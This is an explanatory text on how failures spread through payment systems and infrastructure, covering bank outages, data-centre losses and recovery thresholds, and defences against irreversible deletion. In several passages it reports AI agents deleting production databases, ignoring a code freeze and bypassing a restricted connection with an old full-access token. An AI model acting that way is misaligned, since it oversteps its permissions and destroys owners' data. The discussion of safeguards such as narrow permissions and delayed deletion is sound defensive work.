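Banks can make the shortage worse by holding back payments out of caution. If B hears about the fault and keeps its 20, C can pay A only its own 20, and the day's payments fall from 60 to 20. If C keeps its money too, all payments stop. All three banks then end the day with 20 each, as on a normal day, so their balances alone would show no sign of trouble.

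### The Bank of New York, November 1985

The Bank of New York was one of four institutions that handled most trades in US government bonds for the big Wall Street brokers. When a seller delivered bonds to the bank, Fedwire automatically took the price from the bank's account and paid the seller. The bank then passed the bonds to the buyer and got its money back, so its overdraft normally lasted only a short time.

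*Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) describes a software failure at one bank on 21 November 1985. Newly installed software had a flaw that made it fail at 32,000 transactions, which the bank had reached during record trading the day before. The failure damaged the database of accounts and transactions, so the bank could not tell the Federal Reserve where to send the bonds. Meanwhile, bonds kept arriving and Fedwire kept paying for them.

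The New York Fed, the branch of the Federal Reserve that dealt with the bank, heard about a software problem at around 11:30 am but did not learn until the afternoon that the bank couldn't deliver bonds. The overdraft was more than $20 billion by 2:15 pm and nearly $30 billion by 8:30 pm. The New York Fed kept Fedwire's payment service open until 2:15 the next morning so the bank could deliver what it could and borrow from others.

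The Federal Reserve then lent the bank the rest overnight. Its chairman, Paul Volcker, told Congress that the loan was $22.6 billion (*Statement by Paul A. Volcker*, 1985). Ennis and Price put the total credit at $23.6 billion because they include another $1 billion that the bank overdrew after miscalculating its position. The loan alone was one and a half times the bank's total assets.

Unlike Bank A in the three-bank example, which absorbed other banks' money, the Bank of New York took in bonds and paid out money it didn't have. Other banks would have run short only if the Federal Reserve had stopped covering the Bank of New York's payments. Volcker said that a refusal would presumably have forced other banks into overdraft. He thought that closing a key clearing operation in the middle of the day could at worst have caused "a chain reaction of losses".

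Events the next day gave some support to this view. By 11 am the bank had run up another $2 billion overdraft, and the New York Fed stopped accepting bonds for it for about an hour and a half. Some other firms then became less willing or able to transfer bonds among themselves. Later that day the bank fixed its computers and repaid the loan with $5 million in interest, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank 'Glitch'*.

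Most computer failures at banks only delay payments, as one at JPMorgan Chase did in November 2026. Even so, Ennis and Price worry that central bank rescues encourage carelessness. A bank that expects to be rescued has less reason to pay for testing and backup sites, and its customers have less reason to choose a more reliable competitor. In 1985, Volcker suggested that a special penalty rate might be appropriate when a bank needs a very large loan because of its own computer problems. The Federal Reserve's *Policy to deal with exceptionally large borrowings from discount window* followed in May 1986.

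Ennis and Price also question whether there was a good reason to intervene at all. They argue that everyone in a clearing system has contracts with other participants, so the parties could agree in advance on who bears the cost of a failure.

### A simulated failure at a large bank

Eisenbach and colleagues, then all at the New York Fed, studied how much a cyberattack on one large bank would affect the rest. Using Fedwire payments from 2018, they removed a full day's outgoing payments from one of the five most active banks, and repeated this for each bank and each day. The bank still received money, as A does in the example. They counted another bank as impaired if its end-of-day reserves were more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days.

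On average, about 6% of the other banks were impaired, but these included some of the largest and held about 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank's. The published version of the study, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), revises the 38% average to 31% of the network.

An "impaired" bank in this simulation still makes all its payments, and with the plentiful reserves of 2018, many such banks could probably have done so in reality. The 31% is therefore the share of the banking system that would fall well below its usual reserves, and the share that would fail could be much smaller.

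In a second simulation, banks could hoard cash. Each stopped paying for the rest of the day once its payments exceeded its receipts by more than they ever had in 2018. Hoarding increased the impaired share by only about 1%, but the payments banks failed to make could exceed 2.5 times the daily gross domestic product (GDP) of the United States. Both results are possible because a hoarding bank protects its own balance by not paying others, as the three-bank example shows.

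The effect, 2.5 times daily GDP, is only about 7% of the payments Fedwire carries on an ordinary day, so the comparison with GDP makes it look larger than it is. US GDP in 2018 was about $20.6 trillion, or $82 billion for each of the 250 days Fedwire was open, and Fedwire ordinarily carries about 34 times that daily figure. The affected payments could still include many wages and supplier bills.

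If the failure lasts five days, other banks' total shortage in the 2018 data grows from $122 billion on the first day to about $1 trillion by the fifth. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) repeats the exercise with data from 2020 and finds growth from $160 billion to roughly $1.5 trillion. An attack during the pandemic market turmoil of late February or early March would have had about 50% more impact than one at any other time that year.

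An attacker can choose the day when a failure would do the most harm, and accidents caused by faults that appear only under heavy load also tend to happen on such days. The Bank of New York's software failed after record trading, and Microsoft's email servers failed in 2026 when traffic was at its peak.

### A real failure at a shared supplier

Many banks rent software from specialist suppliers, so one supplier's failure can stop several banks at once. Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, studied a real multi-day attack on one such supplier, but do not disclose the supplier's name or the dates. The supplier took its systems offline to limit the damage, as UnitedHealth did with Change Healthcare, and some of the supplier's customers lost their usual connection to Fedwire.

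On the first day, these banks sent 33% fewer payments than other banks, and 46% less by value. They would have sent none if they had not switched to slower, more manual methods. Banks that didn't depend on the supplier then received less money than usual. The smaller ones tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve and the larger ones from other banks, while the very largest used their own reserves. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, which helped the affected banks catch up before the shortage spread much further.

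The attack disrupted only 0.32% of Fedwire payments on the first day, partly because the giant banks that send most payments usually connect to Fedwire directly. The attack therefore confirms that a shortage can pass from one bank to another, but not that it would grow as large as it did in the simulations. It also weakens Ennis and Price's argument about contracts, because some banks had to borrow after a failure at a supplier they did not rely on.

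Larger suppliers could do more damage. Eisenbach and colleagues simulated the failure of one that serves several large and medium-sized banks, and found that it would on average impair banks holding 60% of all bank assets. Small banks could also impair a major bank if enough of them failed together. On 23 of the 250 days in 2018, some group of banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could have impaired one of the five most active banks. The groups needed 24 members on average.

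In *Systemic Cyber Risk*, Baker and Lee (2026) built an index of this exposure that covers about 5,000 financial firms and suppliers. They multiply each firm's technical weakness by its importance to the financial system, add up the results and adjust the total for how active attackers are. Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple are among the suppliers that contribute most. The index measures exposure to attacks, but an accidental fault in one of these companies' products could affect many of the same banks.

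### How losses spread through debts

In the three-bank example, the banks lacked cash but could pay in the end. If a bank fails for good, its creditors may never get all their money back, and some of them may fail too. Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe published the standard rule for working out who can pay what in 2001. Suppose bank *i* has cash *c*ᵢ and owes *L*ᵢ in total, and *a*ⱼᵢ is the share of bank *j*'s debts that it owes to bank *i*. Bank *i* then pays

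*p*ᵢ = min(*L*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ⱼᵢ*p*ⱼ)

A bank pays all it owes or all it has, whichever is less. What it has depends on what other banks pay, so the rule must hold for every bank at once. In the example, setting A's payment to zero means B pays 20 and C pays 40, as in the table.

If all three banks start with no cash, the rule has more than one solution. Everyone paying 100 is consistent with it, but so is nobody paying anything, because each bank is waiting for another. A small amount of cash at any one bank rules out the second outcome.

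Prasanna Gai and Sujit Kapadia in 2010, and Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in 2015, found that dense links between banks absorb small shocks but spread large ones.

Suppose a bank has lent 20% of its assets to other banks in equal amounts, and it fails if it loses more than 4% of its assets. If it has lent to four banks, the failure of one costs it 5%, and it fails too. If it has lent to eight, it survives one failure, which costs it 2.5%, but not two, which cost it 5%. A single failure therefore usually doesn't spread in a dense network, but if several banks fail, many others will have lent to at least two of them and will fail too.

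Dividing the system into separate groups has the opposite effect. Suppose a bank fails and leaves its creditors with a loss, and ten other banks can each absorb a loss of 5.

| Total loss | All ten banks share it | Two banks share it and have no links to the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 each, and none fail | 20 each, and two fail |
| 80 | 8 each, and all ten fail | 40 each, and two fail |

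Together the ten banks can absorb 50, so sharing a loss saves them all unless it exceeds that amount, in which case sharing makes them all fail. *DebtRank* (2015) adds that no single pattern of links is safest in every situation, because market liquidity (how easily banks can sell what they own) also matters.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A financial firm can lose a large sum before its staff understand what is happening. In July 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital incorrectly installed new code in the system that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The system still contained a defective old function that Knight no longer meant to use. When the market opened on 1 August, certain orders triggered this function. It could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading.

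According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. The SEC found that this left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and a bet of about $3.15 billion against others. Knight lost over $460 million.

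An AI agent with permission to trade could make a similar mistake just as quickly. Much of the money Knight lost presumably went to the traders on the other side, so the financial system as a whole lost far less than Knight did. But when an agent deletes a database, no one else's gain offsets the owner's loss.

### What financial authorities say about agents

In a June 2026 report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, said that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify risks to the financial system (Reuters, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). Financial firms already use AI agents for tasks such as fraud detection and customer service, and the FSB "strongly" encouraged their boards to consider safeguards.

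The report proposed 12 practices for adopting AI. They cover firm-wide governance, the management of AI systems from start to finish, cybersecurity, and risks from outside suppliers, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has since finalized them, according to its main web page, *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies*.

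People can't review everything a large number of agents do. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) describes how this limit shaped the FSB's advice on human oversight. Using AI to monitor the agents is probably unavoidable at that scale, but a monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may share their faults. Nagaraj and Lee modelled this kind of dependence.

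In August Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), gave a further warning, published as *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). The blogger elmerdata points out in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem* that Bailey's letter was about cyber risk from the most advanced models, and that he did not call autonomous agents a systemic risk. The FSB has therefore said only that agents could make financial trouble worse, not that they could start a crisis themselves.

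### What a central bank cannot lend

The comparison with payments fits some software failures well. A bank's reserves are like a server's spare capacity, because both can absorb a disturbance before it spreads. During a cloud outage, an agent that claims extra servers for its owner leaves fewer for everyone else, much as a bank that hoards reserves leaves less money for other banks.

Models of financial losses are less useful for software failures, because ten creditors of a failed bank divide its loss between them, while ten companies that depend on the same failed service all lose the whole service. Extra links therefore don't reduce the harm to each company unless they lead to other suppliers that can take over.

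The Federal Reserve also has powers that rescuers in other sectors lack. It could create $22.6 billion overnight and extend the business day until the early morning. No cloud provider can create servers in the same way, and nobody can delay when a hospital's generator runs out of fuel.

The biggest difference is that a loan can't restore a lost record of who owns what. It can replace money stuck at a failed bank, because any dollar will pay a debt. Eisenbach and colleagues acknowledge that lending may be less effective when an attack corrupts a bank's data or makes it unavailable. Because Fedwire payments are final, a bank with doubtful records would probably stop sending them until it had rebuilt its data. The authorities might have to close banks temporarily to give them time to do this.

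Suppose bank A's software starts working again but has lost its list of debts. After the central bank's loan to B, A holds 120 and has no record that it owes B 100. More cash would not help, but B has its own record of the debt and can send A a copy. Something similar happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which disabled the Bank of New York's two main computer centres and cut many of its communication lines. Time magazine quoted an executive at a bond-clearing company who had sent records of $400 billion in trades to the bank by taxi.

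Ordinary customers seldom have such complete records. A depositor may have last month's statement but no proof of yesterday's balance, which is one reason some banks keep protected copies of their accounts in data vaults. *Cyber runs*, by Duffie and Younger, examines whether a cyberattack could cause large depositors to withdraw their money in a panic. Its analysis of 12 major US financial institutions suggests that they have enough liquid assets to cover such withdrawals. But a bank also needs to know how much it owes each depositor before it can pay them.

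The 1985 loan worked because the Bank of New York had its computers running again by the next day. The Federal Reserve held bonds belonging to the bank's customers as security, so it was unlikely to lose money. If the bank had permanently lost its records, the bonds would still have been safe, but the customers would have had to establish who owned which bonds from whatever records they had kept.

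## When damage can no longer be repaired

A bank that loses its list of debts can sometimes rebuild it from its creditors' copies. Whether damage is permanent therefore depends on what survives elsewhere and on what people need to get back. "Irrecoverable" can mean four different things.

1. Lost data. Nobody has a usable copy of the records.
2. A service that cannot restart. The records may be safe, but starting the service requires something that is also down.
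3. A failed institution. The company or agency closes before engineers finish the repair.
4. A society that does not regain its former capacity. Services such as power, health care and payments stay far below their earlier level for good.

Each of these can happen without the next. For example, a service can restart without its old data, and customers can carry on after the company that served them closes. AI agents caused none of the failures described below, most of which began with a fire or an attack by people.

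### South Korea's lost files

On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room so that any battery fire would not reach the servers. One of the batteries caught fire during the move, and the whole room burned. Staff shut down the rest of the centre early the next morning. In total, 709 government systems stopped, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* ("Directions for AI government infrastructure governance and innovation") by South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (2026).

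Officials first said that the fire at South Korea's NIRS data centre had taken down 647 government systems. The fire destroyed 96 of these, and staff shut down the other 551 to protect them from the heat, according to Asia News Network's *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*. The government took almost two weeks to find out how many of its systems were down. It corrected the total to 709 on 9 October, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*.

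One of the destroyed systems was G-Drive, where officials stored their working documents. An interior ministry official described it as "large-capacity, low-performance storage" that, unlike other systems, had no backup. The ministry considers its 858 terabytes completely lost, according to Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. *South Korea* (2025), a reposted news report, says that since 2018 the government had advised officials to save their work on G-Drive instead of on their own computers. This protected documents if a laptop was stolen, but it also removed copies on individual computers that might have survived the fire.

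Reports disagree about how many people lost files. Asia Business Daily gives 125,000 actual users, and the reposted report says nearly 191,000 employees had space on the drive. Lee (2025), in *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup*, puts the number at about 750,000 officials. The highest figure may include everyone entitled to an account. Averaged over 125,000 users, the loss is about 7 gigabytes each.

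The ministry believes that final reports survived because officials also kept documents for approval in a separate system. If so, the losses were mainly drafts, notes and working files, though the personnel ministry reportedly kept all its work on G-Drive. Asia Business Daily's *All Top-Priority Systems Fully Restored* reports that the data centre's director, who had an interest in saying so, said nothing else of substance was missing except backup data for the day of the fire.

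Services resumed without the files. The committee counts 693 systems as restored in Daejeon by 14 November, and the other 16, which moved to a centre in Daegu, by 30 December, 95 days after the fire. This count covers working systems, not the contents of G-Drive.

The delay occurred because none of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server elsewhere, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. One agency had asked for a standby for a top-priority system in March 2024, but the data centre refused until the government had settled its policy on standbys.

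A data centre fire in India in June 2026 may have caused another large loss. The Irish Times' *Even the cloud cannot solve everything* (2026) reports that one company feared losing more than 20 years of business data. As in Nagaraj and Lee's model, quicker detection can't help once the last copy is gone.

### Maersk's missing copy

On 27 June 2017, a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine into companies around the world. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost the part of its network it needed to restart everything else. The common account that Maersk rebuilt its whole network from one surviving server in Ghana is only partly right.

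*Sobering account of the NotPetya cyberattack* (2018) quotes Andy Greenberg's investigation for Wired, which reported that Maersk's staff found backups of almost all the company's individual servers, made three to seven days before the attack. These were of little use because the staff could not find a backup of the domain controllers, which hold a map of the network and control who may use which systems.

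Maersk had about 150 domain controllers that constantly copied their data to one another, so any of them could replace the rest. This protected the company very well against a broken machine but very poorly against a shock that hit them all, such as NotPetya. The attack wiped every controller at once, except for one in Ghana that a power cut had already knocked offline, as Bekker (2018) recounts from the same article.

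The connection from Ghana was so slow that sending the data to Britain would have taken days, and none of the local staff had a British visa. So one of them flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and gave it to a colleague at the airport, who carried it to London, according to Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018).

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days after the NotPetya attack, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. He said the job would normally take at least six months. Deloitte, the consulting firm that helped Maersk, writes in *Delivering sustainable transformation* that NotPetya infected more than 60,000 PCs and that rebuilding everything took five weeks. The chairman may have counted only the machines and programs that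 Maersk needed most urgently.

Maersk was never close to collapse. Snabe said shipping volume fell by 20% while the company worked with almost no computers, according to CIO Dive. The attack cost between $250 million and $300 million, according to the annual report figure cited in FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. Revenue still grew by 13% in 2017, according to Maersk's *Annual Report 2017* (2018).

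Without the power cut in Ghana, Maersk would probably have had to recreate its accounts and access rules by hand, which would have been slow but possible. Most services whose parts need one another to start can also be recovered slowly. Suppose engineers have to log in before they can restore a database, but the login system reads its list of users from that database. They can build a temporary login system, much as a grid operator uses a power plant that can start without outside electricity. AWS's engineers had a milder problem of this kind with their repair tools in October 2025. If the data and the people who understand the system survive, a service is rarely impossible to restart, and the more common danger is that restarting it takes longer than its owner can wait.

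### When an institution runs out of time

Suppose the physiotherapy booking service costs £20,000 a month to run and has £50,000 in the bank. If it earns nothing while it is down, it can survive a two-month repair but not a three-month one, even if the engineers would eventually have recovered every record. After the attack on Change Healthcare, loans gave hospitals more time to wait for repairs.

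Code Spaces, a company that stored other firms' source code, closed in June 2014 after an attacker got into its AWS account and deleted most of its data and backups. The company said it could not afford both to repair the damage and to pay customers the refunds it owed them.

Sometimes data becomes unreachable because the institution storing it has failed. A US public television station lost access to 70 years of recordings (50 terabytes) when its storage supplier went out of business. The recordings still existed in another company's data centre, and the station sued that company to make sure it preserved them, according to Tom's Hardware's *PBS broadcaster loses access to 50TB of data*.

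When one supplier closes, its customers can usually move to a competitor. Moving is much harder if many suppliers close at the same time, or if customers can't take their records with them.

### An illustrative threshold

A society might fail to recover if the damage also disabled the means of repair. The following model is an illustration made for this text, with invented numbers.

Let *D* be the share of a country's services that are down. Working services fail when something they depend on is down. Repair crews need two inputs, such as electricity and communications, and each is available with a probability of 1 − *D*. The change per day is

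d*D*/d*t* = *bD*(1 − *D*) − *rD*(1 − *D*)²

where *b* is the rate at which failures spread and *r* is the rate of repair when crews have everything they need. The first term represents new failures and the second represents repairs. The two are equal when *r*(1 − *D*) = *b*, so the irrecoverable threshold is

*D*\* = 1 − *b*/*r*

Below this level, repairs outpace new failures and services return. Above it, the country loses everything unless help arrives from outside. With *b* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.8. If *r* falls to 0.2, perhaps because crews have fewer spare parts, the threshold drops to 0.5.

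| Services down | New failures per day | Repairs per day, *r* = 0.5 | Repairs per day, *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The failures and repairs are percentages of all services. When 70% of services are down, the country recovers if *r* is 0.5 and collapses if *r* is 0.2.

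Near the threshold, recovery and collapse are hard to tell apart. If *r* is 0.5 and one outage starts with 78% of services down and another with 82%, the figures after a week are about 76% and 83%. After roughly four weeks, the first outage has fallen to 50% and the second has reached 90%. A long outage with little visible progress could therefore still end in full recovery.

The threshold also depends heavily on how many inputs repair needs. If crews needed a third input, such as an AI service that engineers had come to rely on for diagnosing faults, the threshold would be 1 − √(*b*/*r*), or about 0.55 instead of 0.8. If crews needed only one input, there would be no threshold, because repairs would outpace failures at every level of damage whenever *r* was larger than *b*. The threshold follows from assuming that repair needs several inputs at once, so the model can't be evidence that a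 real society has one.

Outside help can remove the threshold too. Suppose outside crews, who don't depend on the damaged country's services, repair a fixed share *h* of the failed services each day. The country then recovers from any level of damage if *h* is greater than *b*²/(4*r*). With *r* at 0.5, the crews must repair more than 0.5% of the failed services a day, and with *r* at 0.2, more than 1.25%.

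At the Daejeon data centre, for example, every system was down at the start, and in the basic model no repairs are possible from that point. But electricity, new equipment and specialists came from elsewhere in the country, and the government approved about 178 billion won from its reserves. A national failure would need help from abroad, and in a worldwide failure no outside help would be available.

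### What someone would have to measure

To use the model, researchers would first have to decide what counts as a service. South Korea counted a ministry's home page and a top-priority system as one system each, and officials still needed two weeks to get the total right. To measure a whole country, researchers would have to weight a water supply more heavily than a website, and people could reasonably disagree about how much more.

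The spread rate *b* should include only failures caused by other failures. It is difficult to measure because services that fail at the same time may instead have suffered a common shock. It could also rise during an outage, as batteries run down and hospitals use up their fuel.

The repair rate is easier to observe. By 9 October the Daejeon centre had restored 193 of its 709 systems (27.2%). It had restored 424 by 21 October, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Fire Disruption*, and 631 by 31 October. On average, staff restored about 3% of the remaining systems a day up to 9 October, 5% a day from then until 21 October, and 12% a day from then until 31 October.

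Repairs may have sped up because each working system made the next one easier to restore, as in the model. But crews also needed until mid-October to clean dust from equipment in the other rooms on the burned floor, and the government approved most of the money on 21 October. Researchers can't separate these causes by studying one recovery. They would need records of many outages that list what each repair had to wait for.

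### Could a society fail to recover?

Writers on catastrophic risk disagree about how a very large failure becomes permanent. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two ways AI could cause such a disaster. In the conventional account, a single decisive event, such as an attack by a superintelligent AI, ends humanity or its prospects. In the other, smaller harms accumulate and weaken society's resilience until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

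The threshold model gives a rough picture of the slower route. As *r* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, nothing dramatic happens, but a 70% outage goes from survivable to fatal. If this is happening, similar outages should take longer to repair over time, but the large outages on record differ too much to show whether they do. Some have led to improvements. After the data centre disconnections in Virginia, for example, regulators responded by drafting binding rules. Some losses of resilience, such as the retirement of the last employees who can run a waterworks by hand, might not show up in outage records until it is too late.

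In *Trade Off*, Korowicz (2012) describes a faster collapse that starts in the financial system. His scenario, written during the euro-area debt crisis, begins with the euro area's collapse. Banks fail, companies can't pay for goods, and missing parts halt production elsewhere, which causes more losses for banks. In his account, the supply-chain failure could keep spreading even between solvent buyers and sellers whose banks still work. He warns of worldwide "irretrievable supply-chain failure" and defines collapse as an irreversible loss of social and economic complexity.

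Later simulations support part of this mechanism. Researchers modelled 1,001 scenarios based on the Covid-19 shock and found that supply chain failures amplified the spread of losses between banks by 70%, according to Complexity Science Hub's *Supply chain crises increase banks' credit risks by 70%*. Links between banks in turn increased the financial risk from individual firms by 12% to 28%. The two kinds of failure make each other worse, but a 70% increase, which turns a loss of 100 into 170, does not explain why factories and banks could never reopen. The euro area also survived, so the scenario itself remains untested.

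In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that widespread infrastructure failure does not by itself establish a permanent loss. They accept that failures can spread between services and that a disaster can damage the institutions that would organize the response. A society might, for example, keep its engineers and equipment but lose the ability to send them where they are needed. In their view, someone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed, not just show that society would fail to recover by some date.

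They write the chance of a permanent outcome that comes with a catastrophe as

*p* × (1 − *Q*)

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of avoiding a permanent loss if it happens. With illustrative values of 1% for *p* and 98% for *Q*, the result is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Someone can agree with Korowicz that a huge failure is quite likely and still think that permanent collapse is very unlikely. Permanent losses without a catastrophe, such as a gradual loss of human control, need a separate calculation.

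The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more emphasis on recovery, arguing in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that policy should concentrate on making society resilient to harms nobody predicted. They recommend preparing for such harms and don't guarantee that society will recover without that preparation.

South Korea's health officials showed such resilience when the Daejeon fire stopped the national system for reporting infectious diseases for a month. They collected urgent reports through a telephone hotline and many of the others through ordinary online forms. For 21 diseases that they later compared, the forms had recorded 3,913 cases and the restored system showed 4,098, some of which laboratories may have confirmed only afterwards. But the forms ran on commercial cloud services that the fire had not affected. If those had also been down, staff would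 have had to use telephones, fax machines and paper for far more cases.

The record of large outages fits the last two positions better than the first two. Power returned after the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, Maersk rebuilt its network, and Change Healthcare eventually restored its claims service. Some data was lost for good and some companies closed, but no outage described here permanently reduced what a society could do. The mechanisms that Kasirzadeh and Korowicz describe are plausible up to the point of collapse, but their claim that the collapse would be irreversible has the least evidence.

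### Why past recoveries are limited evidence

A short run of recoveries can't rule out a rare permanent collapse. If 20 large outages have all ended in recovery, the chance of permanent collapse in each could still have been as high as about 14%, because at that rate a run of 20 recoveries would happen about one time in 20. After 100 recoveries, the figure falls to about 3%. These limits assume that future outages will resemble past ones.

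Past outages also left most of the world working. Spain drew power from France and Morocco, and Maersk could put an employee on a commercial flight. None of these outages tested what happens when power, communications, payments and transport fail together across many countries. In the threshold model, a country with 30% of its services down recovers whether the threshold is 50% or 80%, so recovery alone doesn't show which threshold applies. The speed of recovery is more informative, because services at first return about six times as fast when *r* is 0.5 as when it is 0.2.

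Most accounts of severe data loss come from organizations that survived it. At the World Economic Forum, Maersk's chairman described how the company rebuilt its systems, but companies that close after losing their data seldom publish a detailed history.

Better prevention can lower the recovery rate even as it reduces permanent losses. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a safety measure might mainly stop catastrophes that society would have recovered from anyway. Suppose that two of 100 possible catastrophes would be permanent. A measure that prevents 90 of the recoverable ones and one of the permanent ones halves the number of permanent losses, but the chance of recovering from a catastrophe that still happens falls from 98% to about 89%.

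### Irreversible disruption in EU law

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that directly or indirectly causes one of several harms, including "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure".

The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such a disruption within two days of learning about it, compared with 15 days for most serious incidents. An agent that a software company uses to tidy its databases would probably not count as high-risk. However, developers of the most capable general-purpose models also have to report serious incidents, so the company that developed the agent's underlying model could have to report the disruption.

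Two days may be too soon to know whether damage is permanent. After 30 hours, Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether its data was recoverable, and South Korean officials announced the loss of G-Drive only several days after the fire. The Act partly allows for this by accepting an incomplete first report.

A disruption must be both serious and irreversible to meet this part of the definition. If an AI system had caused the blackout in Spain and Portugal, the loss of power alone would probably not have qualified, because operators restored it within a day. Any resulting deaths or serious property damage could still have made it a serious incident under other parts of the definition. Change Healthcare's outage would have been harder to classify, because its claims service took about nine months to return and the Act does not say how long a disruption must last to count as irreversible.

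## Measures that prevent irreversible damage and speed recovery

Engineers developed most defences against permanent loss long before AI agents existed, so the evidence for them comes mainly from accidents that did not involve agents. Only limits on what an agent may delete have much of a track record with agents.

### Narrow, short-lived permissions

An agent can't delete a database if none of the credentials it can reach allows deletion. The owner of the booking service could give a coding agent a credential that works only in the test environment. If the agent has to work in production, its credential can let it create and change things but not delete them. The agent would then list the storage volumes it considers unused, and a person would decide which to remove.

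Withholding permission to delete isn't quite enough, because an agent can also destroy data by overwriting it. For example, a command that moves every appointment to nine o'clock on Monday erases the old times without deleting any appointments.

Credentials that expire quickly are less dangerous if forgotten. The token the agent found at PocketOS would have been useless if it had expired an hour after someone created it. Abdelwahab describes a connection for agents at Railway that uses short-lived tokens. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may manage. The agent then gets a token and a fixed set of tools, and nothing stays on the disk. He writes that it is therefore "not possible for an agent to go rogue", which is true only while the agent uses that connection. An agent can bypass it with an old full-access token left in a file, so the owner also has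 to find and cancel old tokens.

After the Lemkin incident, Replit separated development databases from production ones, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. Lemkin had been able to ask for a freeze but not enforce it.

Some toolmakers are removing dangerous commands. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) announces that version 8 of Prisma, a tool for managing databases, has no reset command. This removes a convenient way to delete data, but an agent with a broad credential could still write the deletion itself.

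Narrow permissions slow work down because someone has to work out what each job needs, and a job stops if it lacks a permission it needs. Engineers in a hurry therefore tend to grant everything. The evidence for narrow permissions comes from incidents in which excess permissions contributed to harm, including the losses at PocketOS and Replit and the Kiro outage. There seems to be no study comparing companies that restrict their agents with companies that don't, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

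### Delayed deletion and second approvals

Delayed deletion puts time between a delete command and the resulting loss. Abdelwahab explains how this delay works on Railway's website in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*.

1. The server checks that the user is an administrator and asks for a second proof of identity if the user has set one up.
2. It marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators.
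3. If someone cancels in that time, it clears the mark and restores the volume.
4. Otherwise it erases the volume from the disk.

If the process hits an error, it clears the mark and reports the failure, which is safer. But the same code deleted a volume immediately if the request didn't ask for a delay or didn't record who made it. A more cautious design would delay every deletion by default and reject incomplete requests.

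Railway's staff knew that the API had no such delay. An employee explained this in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* after another customer lost a volume on 13 April 2026, 11 days before PocketOS did. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API and to backup deletions.

If deletions become permanent only after a delay, detection can prevent irreversible losses. Nagaraj and Lee's model assumes that it cannot. If people are equally likely to notice a mistaken deletion at any moment, and take an average time *m* to do so, the share that nobody catches within a delay *T* is e^(−*T*/*m*).

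| Average time to notice | Lost despite a 48-hour delay | Lost despite a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.03% | Almost none |
| 1 day | 14% | Almost none |
| 1 week | 75% | 1.4% |
| 1 month | 94% | 37% |

In Nagaraj and Lee's fleet, a 48-hour delay would reduce the expected shortfall per agent from 0.304 to about 0.04 if people took a day on average to notice. That is about as good as removing 90% of the extra danger by taking permissions away. This estimate assumes that people can cope with all the cancellations in a month when many agents fail together, and that the warning emails still arrive.

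The table also suggests that a 48-hour delay is plenty for a live database, because users complain within minutes of losing it, but far too short for an archive that someone opens once a month. The delay should be longest for the data people open least often.

The main drawback of delaying deletion is the extra storage. A company that deletes 1% of its data each day needs about 2% more space for a two-day delay and 30% more for a 30-day one. Delays can also confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the Railway user meirelon kept repeating the delete command and reported that it had no effect, because the volumes still appeared in the list. An agent could make the same mistake and look for a more forceful method, so the system's reply should state clearly that the deletion is scheduled.

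A second approval also gives someone a chance to stop the loss. Amazon responded to the Kiro incident by requiring a second person's review for production access. Railway's website requires a second proof of identity, which serves the same purpose because an agent can't normally read a code from its owner's phone.

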